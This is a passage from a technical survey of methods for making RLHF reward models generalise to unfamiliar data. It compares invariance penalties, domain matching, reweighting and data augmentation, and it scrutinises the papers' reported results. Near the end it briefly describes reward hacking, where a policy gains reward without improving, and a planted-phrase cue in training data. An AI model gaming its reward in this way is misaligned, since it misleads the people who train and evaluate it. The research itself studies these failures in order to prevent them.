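| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the training source and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID test pair correctly but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V. The amount of data made little difference. Training on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set.

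Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing to find out what the models had learned. Accuracy on the training source barely fell, to 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V. The models could therefore predict the label almost as well from the text alone, though it should often be impossible to tell which description of an image is correct without seeing the image. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to reject any answer containing irrelevant description.

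Length was only a small part of the problem, since text-only models remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test data. The preferred response was longer in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A penalty that compared these sources could easily detect length, because the relationship between length and the label reverses. It could still miss a text shortcut that worked equally well in all three.

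Li and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to pairs on which text alone fails. They train a standard reward model and a text-only one side by side, and multiply the standard model's loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{full}}+L_{\text{text}}}.$$

Suppose the standard model has a loss of 0.3 on a pair. The pair gets a weight of 0.25 if the text-only model's loss is 0.1, and a weight of 0.8 if that loss is 1.2. The text-only model is discarded after training.

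Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training source fell by 1.2 points. Smaller versions with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points. The new reward models were also better than those with standard training at choosing among 64 candidate answers, in all nine combinations of training dataset and benchmark.

This is a large improvement in out-of-distribution accuracy, but it did not come from comparing sources, since each reward model was trained on one dataset and the others were used only for testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on two or three datasets together would have brought a similar gain. Pooling might help because a text shortcut that works on data from one construction method often fails on data from another.

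Like EIIL, the method finds the examples where a shortcut fails by using a model that relies on that shortcut. Li and colleagues hide the image from this model to reduce the risk that it learns the real cue. The text-only model cannot learn reasons for preference that depend on the image, but it can still learn legitimate reasons visible in the text, such as whether an answer addresses the question, and the weights then reduce the influence of those reasons too. The method also increases the weight of many mislabeled pairs, because the text-only model will often have a high loss on them.

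A text reward model has no image to remove, so it would need another way to isolate the shortcut. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only model with one suited to the shortcut, such as an image-only model, but did not test this on text preferences. One candidate is a model that sees the responses without the prompt. It couldn't judge relevance, but it could learn genuine quality along with length and style, so it would separate the shortcut from quality much less cleanly.

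### Penalties on groups found by an algorithm

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, used the V-REx idea during reinforcement learning. They left the reward model unchanged and penalized the policy for earning unequal rewards in different groups of data. Their method finds the groups without any record of where the data came from.

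A response's return is the total reward the policy collects for it. A classifier assigns each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and learns to maximize the variance between the groups' average returns. The policy learns to maximize average return minus $\beta$ times this variance. The classifier and the policy take turns updating.

For groups of equal size, the policy moves in the direction

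$$\tfrac12\big[1-\beta(R_1-R_2)\big]\nabla R_1+\tfrac12\big[1+\beta(R_1-R_2)\big]\nabla R_2.$$

If group 1 has the higher return, it gets less weight in the update. Once the gap exceeds $1/\beta$, group 1's weight becomes negative, and the update pushes the policy to do worse on that group. The same symmetry made V-REx harmful in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The classifier can increase the variance just by sorting responses into high-return and low-return groups. Zheng and colleagues found an easy group, on which reward rose quickly, and a hard one, on which it rose slowly, but a difference in difficulty doesn't imply a spurious cue. Returns are also hard to compare across prompts, because preference pairs don't determine the absolute level of the reward.

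Zheng and colleagues also multiply RLHF's usual KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, by the probability that a response belongs to the group with the higher return. This gives the policy more freedom on hard examples.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained on HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table compares the paper's method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was run with a fixed KL penalty. Each cell shows how often GPT-4 preferred the method's policy and how often it preferred PPO's. The rest were ties.

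| Version of the method | Harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 40.4% / 25.9% | 29.5% / 6.7% | 34.1% / 17.7% |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2% / 28.5% | 24.6% / 9.2% | 31.3% / 22.9% |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 31.1% / 30.1% | 23.4% / 19.5% | 29.3% / 24.4% |

Human judges gave similar results for the full method. The variance penalty accounts for more of the gain than the adaptive KL penalty. The full method clearly beat direct preference optimization on helpfulness and summaries, but GPT-4 rated the two about equal on harmlessness.

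Zheng and colleagues also tested the policies on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on news articles, which they had not used in training. Their method still performed better. On summaries, for example, its loss rate against PPO without a KL penalty fell from 32.2% on Reddit posts to 12.8% on news articles. Greater stability may explain part of this advantage, since PPO's returns rose and then declined during training, while their method's leveled off.

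These results are only indirect evidence about reward models. They suggest that evening out performance across both groups can improve a policy on unfamiliar prompts, but a reward model that favors long answers will still favor them. A policy could satisfy the penalty by exploiting length equally in both groups.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, looked for groups in the inputs instead of the returns. Their language model reads a user's history and generates the next item the user might want. Each preference pair contains an item the user chose and one they did not. They found that direct preference optimization made the model recommend popular items even more often and rare ones less often.

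Their method, CausalDPO, has three steps:

1. Cluster the model's internal representations of the examples in each batch.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each cluster, based on its distance from the cluster's center.
3. Add a penalty for differences between clusters in the distribution of the model's outputs for the chosen items.

CausalDPO's penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Unlike IRM, it penalizes a model when its predictions are distributed differently between environments. Suppose users in one cluster have clear favorites while those in another are nearly indifferent. An accurate model should be more confident in the first cluster, but CausalDPO penalizes that difference in confidence.

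Zhao and colleagues tested the method under changes in item popularity, time period and exposure (which items users had the chance to see). The table shows how often the correct item was among the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Change between training and test | Best competing method | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018 | Popularity | 1.02% | 1.53% |
| MovieLens-10M | Time period | 0.55% | 0.61% |
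| Book-Crossing | Exposure | 0.59% | 0.64% |

The CausalDPO paper reports an average relative improvement of 17% across its measures. The absolute gains are small because the model has to pick from the entire catalog. Compared with plain direct preference optimization, CausalDPO reportedly took about 20% longer per pass through the data but improved performance by 206% on average. The ablation study provides weaker evidence about the penalty because it removes the whole preference-training stage.

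The loss in direct preference optimization has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with a reward calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so the penalty would be easy to add to a reward model. It is less clear that the clusters would be useful. They partly followed popularity on Yelp2018 and time on MovieLens-10M, which were the factors that changed in those tests. Clusters of preference pairs might mainly follow topic, which would bring back the problems of using subreddits as environments. The impossibility result by Lin and colleagues also applies.

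### An IRM penalty on a learned reward

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the IRMv1 penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of skilled behavior instead of comparisons between responses. Each environment contains demonstrations by a different expert. The experts share a goal but have their own habits, and a reward function learned from pooled demonstrations can give credit for a common habit as if it were part of the goal.

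In the simplest version, the probability of a demonstration $\xi$ is proportional to $\exp(\psi\cdot\varphi(\xi))$, where $\varphi$ contains its features and $\psi$ their weights in the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues show that the penalty for expert $e$ then becomes

$$\big\lVert\mathbb E_e[\varphi(\xi)]-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\xi)]\big\rVert^2.$$

The first average comes from the expert's demonstrations and the second from the behavior the reward predicts. If two experts differ on a feature, a single prediction cannot match both, so the penalty pushes the representation to drop or shrink that feature. The representation can keep features on which all experts agree.

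The first test of the penalty used a small grid in which experts took three different routes to the same corner, with most demonstrations following one route. The learned reward overfitted the demonstrated routes without the penalty, but with it the reward pointed towards the goal and reflected all the routes. These results come from looking at maps of the learned rewards.

They then used five simulated robot tasks with ten demonstrations each, and added random noise to the experts' actions to vary the demonstrations. A classifier learned to distinguish the experts' actions from those of a policy in training, and its output provided the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues applied the IRMv1 penalty to this classifier. To test the learned reward, they used it to train a new policy from scratch on a robot whose body mass they had changed. The table shows results for AIRL, one of three inverse reinforcement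 learning algorithms they tested, with the new policy scored by the task's true reward. The smoothness penalty is a general form of regularization that does not use environments.

| Task | Pooled, no penalty | Smoothness penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
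| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across the three algorithms and five tasks, the IRMv1 penalty beat pooled training in all 15 comparisons and beat the smoothness penalty in 14. But on Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty alone achieved at least four fifths of IRMv1's improvement over pooled training. Much of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from regularizing an unstable reward, and pooled training without regularization was a weak baseline.

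The choice of settings also favors the new method. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each task, apparently by performance on the altered robots, and they call this dependence on tuning the main limitation. They tried four nonzero weights for the IRMv1 penalty but only two for smoothness, so the IRMv1 penalty had more chances to produce a good result. Scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 935 for the IRMv1 penalty on Ant.

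The penalty can be applied to preference pairs fairly directly, but the assumption about experts is harder to transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that every expert performs the same task nearly optimally, so the differences between experts are irrelevant to the goal. But annotators who disagree about jargon or refusals may have different goals.

The robot tasks also have a known true reward, which provides a clear measure of success on the altered robots. Preference data have no known true reward, so researchers can test a reward model trained across sources only by how well it predicts another source's labels.

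## Treating the response-generating policy as the environment

A narrower division than whole datasets keeps the annotators and instructions fixed and lets only the response-generating policy vary. If annotators compare two responses without knowing which language models wrote them, the policy can influence their choice only through the text. For a policy $\pi$, the probability of collecting prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$ and a label saying that $y$ won is then

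$$P_\pi=P(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)\,\omega(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

A new policy changes the second and third factors but not the labeling rule $\omega$. IRM's main assumption is therefore more plausible across policies than across datasets, although annotators could still raise their standards as the models improve.

### Data that record the policy

| Data | Policies | Prompts | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
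| UltraFeedback | 17 language models | Random assignment of models to prompts | GPT-4 throughout |
| First turns in the PRISM dataset | 21 language models | Several models answer the same prompt | Same user for all answers to a prompt |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness data | Models from three collection stages | Change between stages | Pool of workers changed |
| LMArena votes | Logged, but anonymous to the voter | Each user writes their own | Users change over time |

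UltraFeedback comes closest to changing only the inputs between environments. Each pair normally contains responses from two different models, so the natural environment is a combination of models. Seventeen models form 136 combinations, which leaves about 2,500 pairs for each. Grouping pairs by the winning model would give larger groups, but it would make the environment depend on the label. GPT-4 also scored four responses together, so its rating of one may depend on which models wrote the other three.

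In HH-RLHF, the prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, which the models used at that stage of data collection helped write, so changing the policy changes the prompts even if the workers stay the same. In arena data, the available models change over time, so votes on an old model and a new one may come from different users asking about different things.

### When pooled training is already enough

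If only the inputs change, the correct reward model is the same for every policy, and pooled training may find it without a penalty. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* tests this with a new version of Colored MNIST, in which the label is the digit's class, without noise. The researchers color images at random, then select them so that color matches the label more often in training than in the test, at the same rates as in the original version. Color strongly predicts the label in training but adds no information for a model that recognizes the digit. With 1,000 to 60,000 training images, IRM and pooled training performed similarly. IRM did better in three other versions, where color carried information about the label that shape did not.

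*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result for a large set of such problems. If the model class contains the true rule, fitting the training data by maximum likelihood is as good as any algorithm, up to a constant factor. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is maximum likelihood, so the result favors pooled training if some reward model in the class reproduces the annotators' choices. With $n$ training examples, the error shrinks in proportion to

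$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much the training data and the new data reveal about each direction of the model's weights. For a linear reward head, this quantity is large when the new policy's responses differ in ways that the training responses hardly did. A penalty cannot supply the missing variation.

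A penalty can help more when the reward model is too limited to represent the annotators' rule. Suppose annotators like extra detail in short answers but dislike padding in long ones. They prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs from policy A, which writes short answers, and in 40% of pairs from policy B, which writes long ones. The two responses in every pair differ by 50 words, and the limited reward model can only give the same bonus for 50 extra words, regardless of the answer's length.

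| Reward model | Bonus on A | Bonus on B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, pooled training | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.611 | 0.673 |
| Limited, pooled training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.658 | 0.718 |
| Limited, strict IRMv1 penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Limited, fitted to B only | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.795 | 0.673 |

The penalty improves the limited model on B by making it ignore length, even though the same rule labels both policies' responses. A developer who knows that the policy now writes like B would do better to refit the reward model to B. A penalty might also help regularize the model when data are scarce, but scarce data also make the penalty's estimates noisy.

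### DIAL: matching responses from two domains

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL that needs no preference labels in the domain where the reward model will be used. It learns from preference pairs in a source domain and unlabeled prompts and responses in a target domain. The language model has a reward head and a second head, the domain critic. Training alternates between three tasks:

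1. The critic learns to give source responses higher scores than target responses. A penalty on its gradient limits how quickly its scores can change.
2. The language model changes its representations to shrink the gap between the critic's average scores for the two domains.
3. The language model and the reward head minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on the source pairs.

The largest gap such a critic can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that one set of representations would have to move to coincide with the other.

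Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. The table compares DIAL with ordinary training on source labels alone and with two versions that had target labels. Results are average accuracies, except for the essay results, which are rank correlations with human scores.

| Transfer | Source labels | DIAL | Target labels | Both sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
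| English Reddit posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| Formally rewritten Reddit posts to the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | n/a |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.857 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as training on target labels, but pooled training on both sets of labels did better. On essays, DIAL fell far short of training on target labels. A simpler method, which also trains the language model to generate the preferred source responses, reached 0.562.

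Another experiment included a spurious cue in training. The reward model had to pick the odd one out from five foods, and during training the other four always came from the same category. If that category is fruit, the rule "not a fruit" works throughout training but fails when the four are vegetables. Average accuracy on new categories was 31.8% with ordinary training and 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% by chance. DIAL did better in all 20 combinations of training and test category.

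Only one experiment used policies as domains. Wu and Choudhury trained a policy with PPO on 227 harmful-sounding prompts, some of them innocent, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. After each of 20 passes, the policy generated one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these unlabeled responses. Across three runs, the policy learned faster and responded correctly to held-out prompts more often than with a fixed reward model. But the adapted reward model was also trained further on the source preferences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DIAL's critic.

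### Real differences that matching can erase

DIAL uses a critic, which does not take the label as input, to push the representations towards the same distribution in both domains. IRM instead constrains how the label depends on the representation.

The difference matters when one policy produces a larger share of good responses than another. Suppose half of policy A's responses are good, compared with 90% of policy B's. A reward model that recognizes quality perfectly can satisfy IRM's condition, but the critic can still distinguish the policies by their share of good responses. If the representation encodes only quality and still classifies A's responses correctly, its distribution can match across the two policies only if half of B's responses look bad, including at least 40 of the 90 good responses in every hundred. Given one good and one bad response from B, the reward model would then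 rank them correctly at most 78% of the time, counting ties as half correct.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general limit of this kind for classifiers:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{\text{labels}}-d_{\text{representations}}\big)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on the source and target, and each $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The bound applies when the labels differ more between domains than the representations do. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which learn invariant representations while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

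This bound does not constrain preference labels when random ordering of the responses balances them. But DIAL matches single responses, so the relevant label is a response's quality. In the language experiment, the target texts were machine translations of posts from the same forums, so both domains had much the same mix of good and bad answers. Nothing keeps that mix similar when a policy improves, or across the weak and strong models that UltraFeedback deliberately includes. Wu and Choudhury gave the matching term a weight of only 0.01, which may limit the damage.

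Even when both domains have the same mix of good and bad responses, DIAL can match good responses in one with bad responses in the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example where representations and label frequencies both match perfectly, yet the source and target error rates add up to 1, so a model that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in the food task, where DIAL could align fruit with vegetables and still learn "not a fruit".

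Their theorem does not rule this out. It bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, assuming the learned reward changes smoothly. For the bound to hold, the true preference would also have to change smoothly, because two pairs can have almost identical representations and opposite labels.

### Reweighting pairs for the current policy

Data from many existing policies may still not cover the policy in training, which matters most. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes policies that concentrate on high-reward responses. Under the usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. It therefore favors responses that the reward model overrates. Most of its pairs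 contain two high-reward responses, and such pairs may be rare in the original data. Saving more snapshots of earlier policies would add little, because an invariance penalty is weak when environments are similar.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits the mismatch between training data and later use into a part due to prompts and a part due to the policy. Using policies as environments addresses only the part due to the policy.

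Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the current policy instead of seeking one that suits every policy. If $\pi_1$ wrote the training responses and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, each pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

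The labeling rule cancels because it is the same for both policies, so the method needs no new labels. In overoptimization, the learned reward keeps rising while response quality stagnates or falls. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a change of inputs combined with a limited reward model. If the reward model could represent the labeling rule exactly, the 2023 maximum-likelihood result implies that weighting would only make less efficient use of the data.

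They trained policies in two or three stages, retraining the reward model before each new stage. A larger reward model, instead of human annotators, labeled the pairs and judged the final policies. The table shows how often each policy's response beat a reference response. Only the first row is an average over several runs.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
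| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Much of this improvement came from a separate change to the KL penalty. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new KL penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with three stages reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain required no change to the reward model. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

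The weights themselves were almost equal. Raw weights would have left too little data. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution and the distributions of pairs differ by a KL divergence of 5, the 278,496 training pairs are worth only about 13 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used

$$\left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1+0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_i$ are the probabilities of the pair under the two policies. This weight can never exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become $10^{40}$ times less likely still keeps 91% of its weight. Exponents up to 30 times larger produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. Retraining may have helped partly because a new reward model makes different mistakes, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. The ablations contain no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would test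 this explanation.

The extra reward models raised training time from 549 to 653 minutes. The method also requires the probability of every training response under the policy that wrote it. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, but public collections of text from many models usually don't include them.

### Collecting new preferences

Weighting cannot add response pairs that the old policy never generated. The alternative is to sample responses from the current policy and have people label them, as Anthropic did in HH-RLHF's online stage. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this approach as effective but expensive and slow.

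Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labeled them in place of people. They then trained a much smaller reward model and optimized the policy against it. After one round, the policy's true reward collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, every method they tested for combining the data prevented this collapse, although some overoptimization remained. Gains mostly leveled off after three rounds.

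Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data. A sample of the pooled pairs no larger than a single round did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the amount of data probably mattered more than the variety of policies. Wolf and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each round and averaged their rewards. With small reward models, averaging was no better than using only the latest model. With larger ones, using either the average or the lowest reward worked nearly as well as pooling.

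These gains are not directly comparable with those from reweighting, because the two studies used different tasks, models and amounts of data. The four rounds would suit an invariance objective, since the same judge labeled all of them and only the policy was changed deliberately. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of combining the rounds, but none penalized differences between rounds.

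## Comparisons with well-tuned pooled training

The PRISM method, CausalRM, CROME and GRM, all published between 2024 and 2026, have made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data. Like IRM, they try to make the reward independent of accidental cues, and their papers often describe this goal as "invariance" or "causality". But they do not penalize differences between sources, so their results do not test whether such penalties work. The results do show how much improvement over ordinary training is possible, and how easily a comparison can mislead.

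### Conditions for a fair comparison

DomainBed gave every image method the same network, data and search budget. A fair comparison of reward models needs similar conditions:

- Every method starts from the same base model and trains on the same preference pairs.
- Every method gets the same number of trial settings. Pooled training has a learning rate, a number of passes and regularization to tune, while a penalty adds its own weight and warm-up length.
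- At least one pooled model draws equally from each source. Penalty methods usually do this, so balanced sampling could otherwise explain their gains.
- Each method runs with several random seeds.
- The test pairs come from a source that contributed nothing to training.
- Nobody chooses settings on the test benchmark. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best will look almost two standard errors better than it really is.

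### The PRISM method and GRM

The PRISM method of Ye and colleagues needs a list of suspected cues. A feature $\phi_j$ measures each cue, such as length, variety of vocabulary, or flattery as rated by GPT-4o. In simplified form, the loss for a batch is

$$\text{mean}\big[-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1K)\big]+\lambda_2\sum_j\operatorname{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2.$$

$K$ measures how similar the two responses are in these features, from 0 to 1. If they are similar, the reward model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss, so training pushes it to rely on some other difference between them. The second term penalizes any correlation between a feature and the reward across the batch.

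Both weights start at 0.01, rise to 0.1 and end at 0.06, so the changes to the loss are small. Subtracting 0.1 from a margin of zero increases the gradient's size only from 0.50 to 0.525. A correlation of 0.7 between length and reward adds at most 0.049 to the loss. The features also include ratings of creativity and helpfulness. If these enter the second term, as the formula implies, the method penalizes a reward model for giving helpful answers higher rewards.

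The training data combine 796,391 pairs from eight datasets. UltraFeedback contributes 43% of the pairs, and the smallest dataset contributes less than 1%. Ye and colleagues do not use the source labels or compare the method with a source-balanced pooled model.

The main test is RewardBench, which averages accuracy over four categories. The strongest competitor with the same base model, Llama-3 8B, was GRM, a 2024 method that regularizes the language model's hidden states.

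| Training method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| GRM | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| PRISM method | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

The original table lists the same Bradley–Terry category scores twice, with a total of 83.6 under "Bradley–Terry" and 84.7 under "RLHFlow", the project that assembled the data. The four scores average 84.7, so the PRISM method gains 3.1 points over this baseline, rather than the 4.2 points calculated from the 83.6 total.

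RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, according to Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. If every prompt counted equally, the standard error of an accuracy of 87.8% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.878\times0.122}{2985}}\approx0.6\text{ points}.$$

If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.85 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point lead over GRM. The comparison is more precise than that because both models answered the same prompts. If exactly one of them was right on 6% of the prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.45 points, but the lead would still be less than two standard errors. The real figures will differ somewhat because the four categories count equally regardless of size.

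The 3.1-point gain over Bradley–Terry training is much harder to attribute to sampling error. That baseline uses the same base model and seems to use data from the same collection, so it is the closest equivalent to pooled training in the table. Ye and colleagues did not specifically tune the two penalty weights, so they are less likely to have fitted them to the benchmark. They report no error bars because they consider the method deterministic. But training with a different data order could still change the score, and we can't tell by how much from one run per method.

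The second benchmark, RM-Bench, tests how reward models handle subtle differences in content and style. The PRISM method's reported average is 71.0, compared with 70.1 for Skywork-Reward, which was trained on other data. Unlike the other models' averages, PRISM's does not match its scores by subject and by difficulty. Its four subject scores average 73.1 and its three difficulty scores average 71.3, so its lead over Skywork-Reward could be 0.9, 1.2 or 3.0 points, depending on which average is used.

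The base model matters too. GRM's three versions on RM-Bench score between 67.3 and 68.2 and use Llama 3, whereas the PRISM model uses Llama 3.1. URM, another method in the same table, scores 67.2 with Llama 3 and 70.0 with Llama 3.1. That difference is about as large as the gap between GRM's best version and the PRISM model.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the PRISM model scores 46.9%, below chance, so something in those pairs still leads it to the wrong answer. Five other models in the table score higher, up to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues found that the PRISM model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on this benchmark, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model. This shows that the penalty removes correlations with the cues it targets, but the result on the hard pairs suggests that this is not enough to make the model accurate on them.

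### CausalRM

CausalRM comes closer to a fair comparison, because every reward model in its main experiments started from the same base model and trained on the same dataset. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's hidden state into two parts, one meant for the causes of preference and one for everything else. Training has four components:

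1. A reward head predicts preferences from the causal part alone.
2. A penalty limits how much information each part can hold.
3. A second head tries to predict preferences from the other part, and the language model learns to make this impossible.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original hidden state from both parts, so neither can become empty without a cost.

This method does not identify the causes of preference. If length predicts the label in the training data, the second head can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Having length in the causal part also helps the reward head. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but it does not distinguish spurious ones from real ones. Lin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make this distinction in general from inputs and labels alone.

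CausalRM nevertheless outperformed ordinary Bradley–Terry training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained on pairs built from two collections of problems and tested on five others. CausalRM averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for ordinary training. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.3 points for either method, so the 2.6-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from two test sets, where accuracy rose by 6.3 and 5.4 points. On a third, ASDiv, ordinary training was slightly better.

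For dialogue, both methods were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on four other sources, where average accuracy was 59.7% for ordinary training and 62.3% for CausalRM. On SHP, both were close to chance, at 54.2% for ordinary training and 53.9% for CausalRM. CausalRM also has four penalty weights to set that ordinary training lacks, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same tuning budget.

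Two specialized competitors, GoalRM and InfoRM, did worse than ordinary training on the unfamiliar mathematics pairs. GoalRM uses a contrastive objective to separate good responses from bad ones, and InfoRM limits the information in the hidden state without dividing it. The ranking changed when Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. The table's policy column shows how often each policy reached the correct final answer on the same five test collections. Before PPO, the figure was 80.0%.

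| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Correct answers by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was only half a point less accurate than a reward model trained on pairs in the ordinary way, but the policy trained with it became far worse than the starting model. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy on familiar problems, a typical sign of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without improving. GoalRM was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, yet the policy trained with it did 5.4 points better. Accuracy on preference pairs, even from unfamiliar sources, would not have predicted either result.

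Yang and colleagues also tested a planted cue by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In pairs where only one response had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, each response had a 30% chance of having the phrase, whether people preferred it or not. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy on HH-RLHF fell by 11.4 points for ordinary training, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. The same kind of test would suit an invariance penalty if the phrase predicted preference more strongly in some sources than in others.

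### CROME

CROME changes the training data but not the reward model's structure. Its reasoning is close to IRM's. Srivastava and colleagues assume that repeating the process with other annotators or response writers would preserve the link between real quality and reward, but might change spurious correlations. IRM would look for that difference by comparing sources, but Srivastava and colleagues trained on one source, UltraFeedback, and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to create the variation.

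Gemini rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and CROME labels the better version as preferred. CROME also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Since neither response answers the question, the reward model has to give them similar scores despite differences in length and style. Before the final training run, CROME keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain.

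The table gives RewardBench scores for models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

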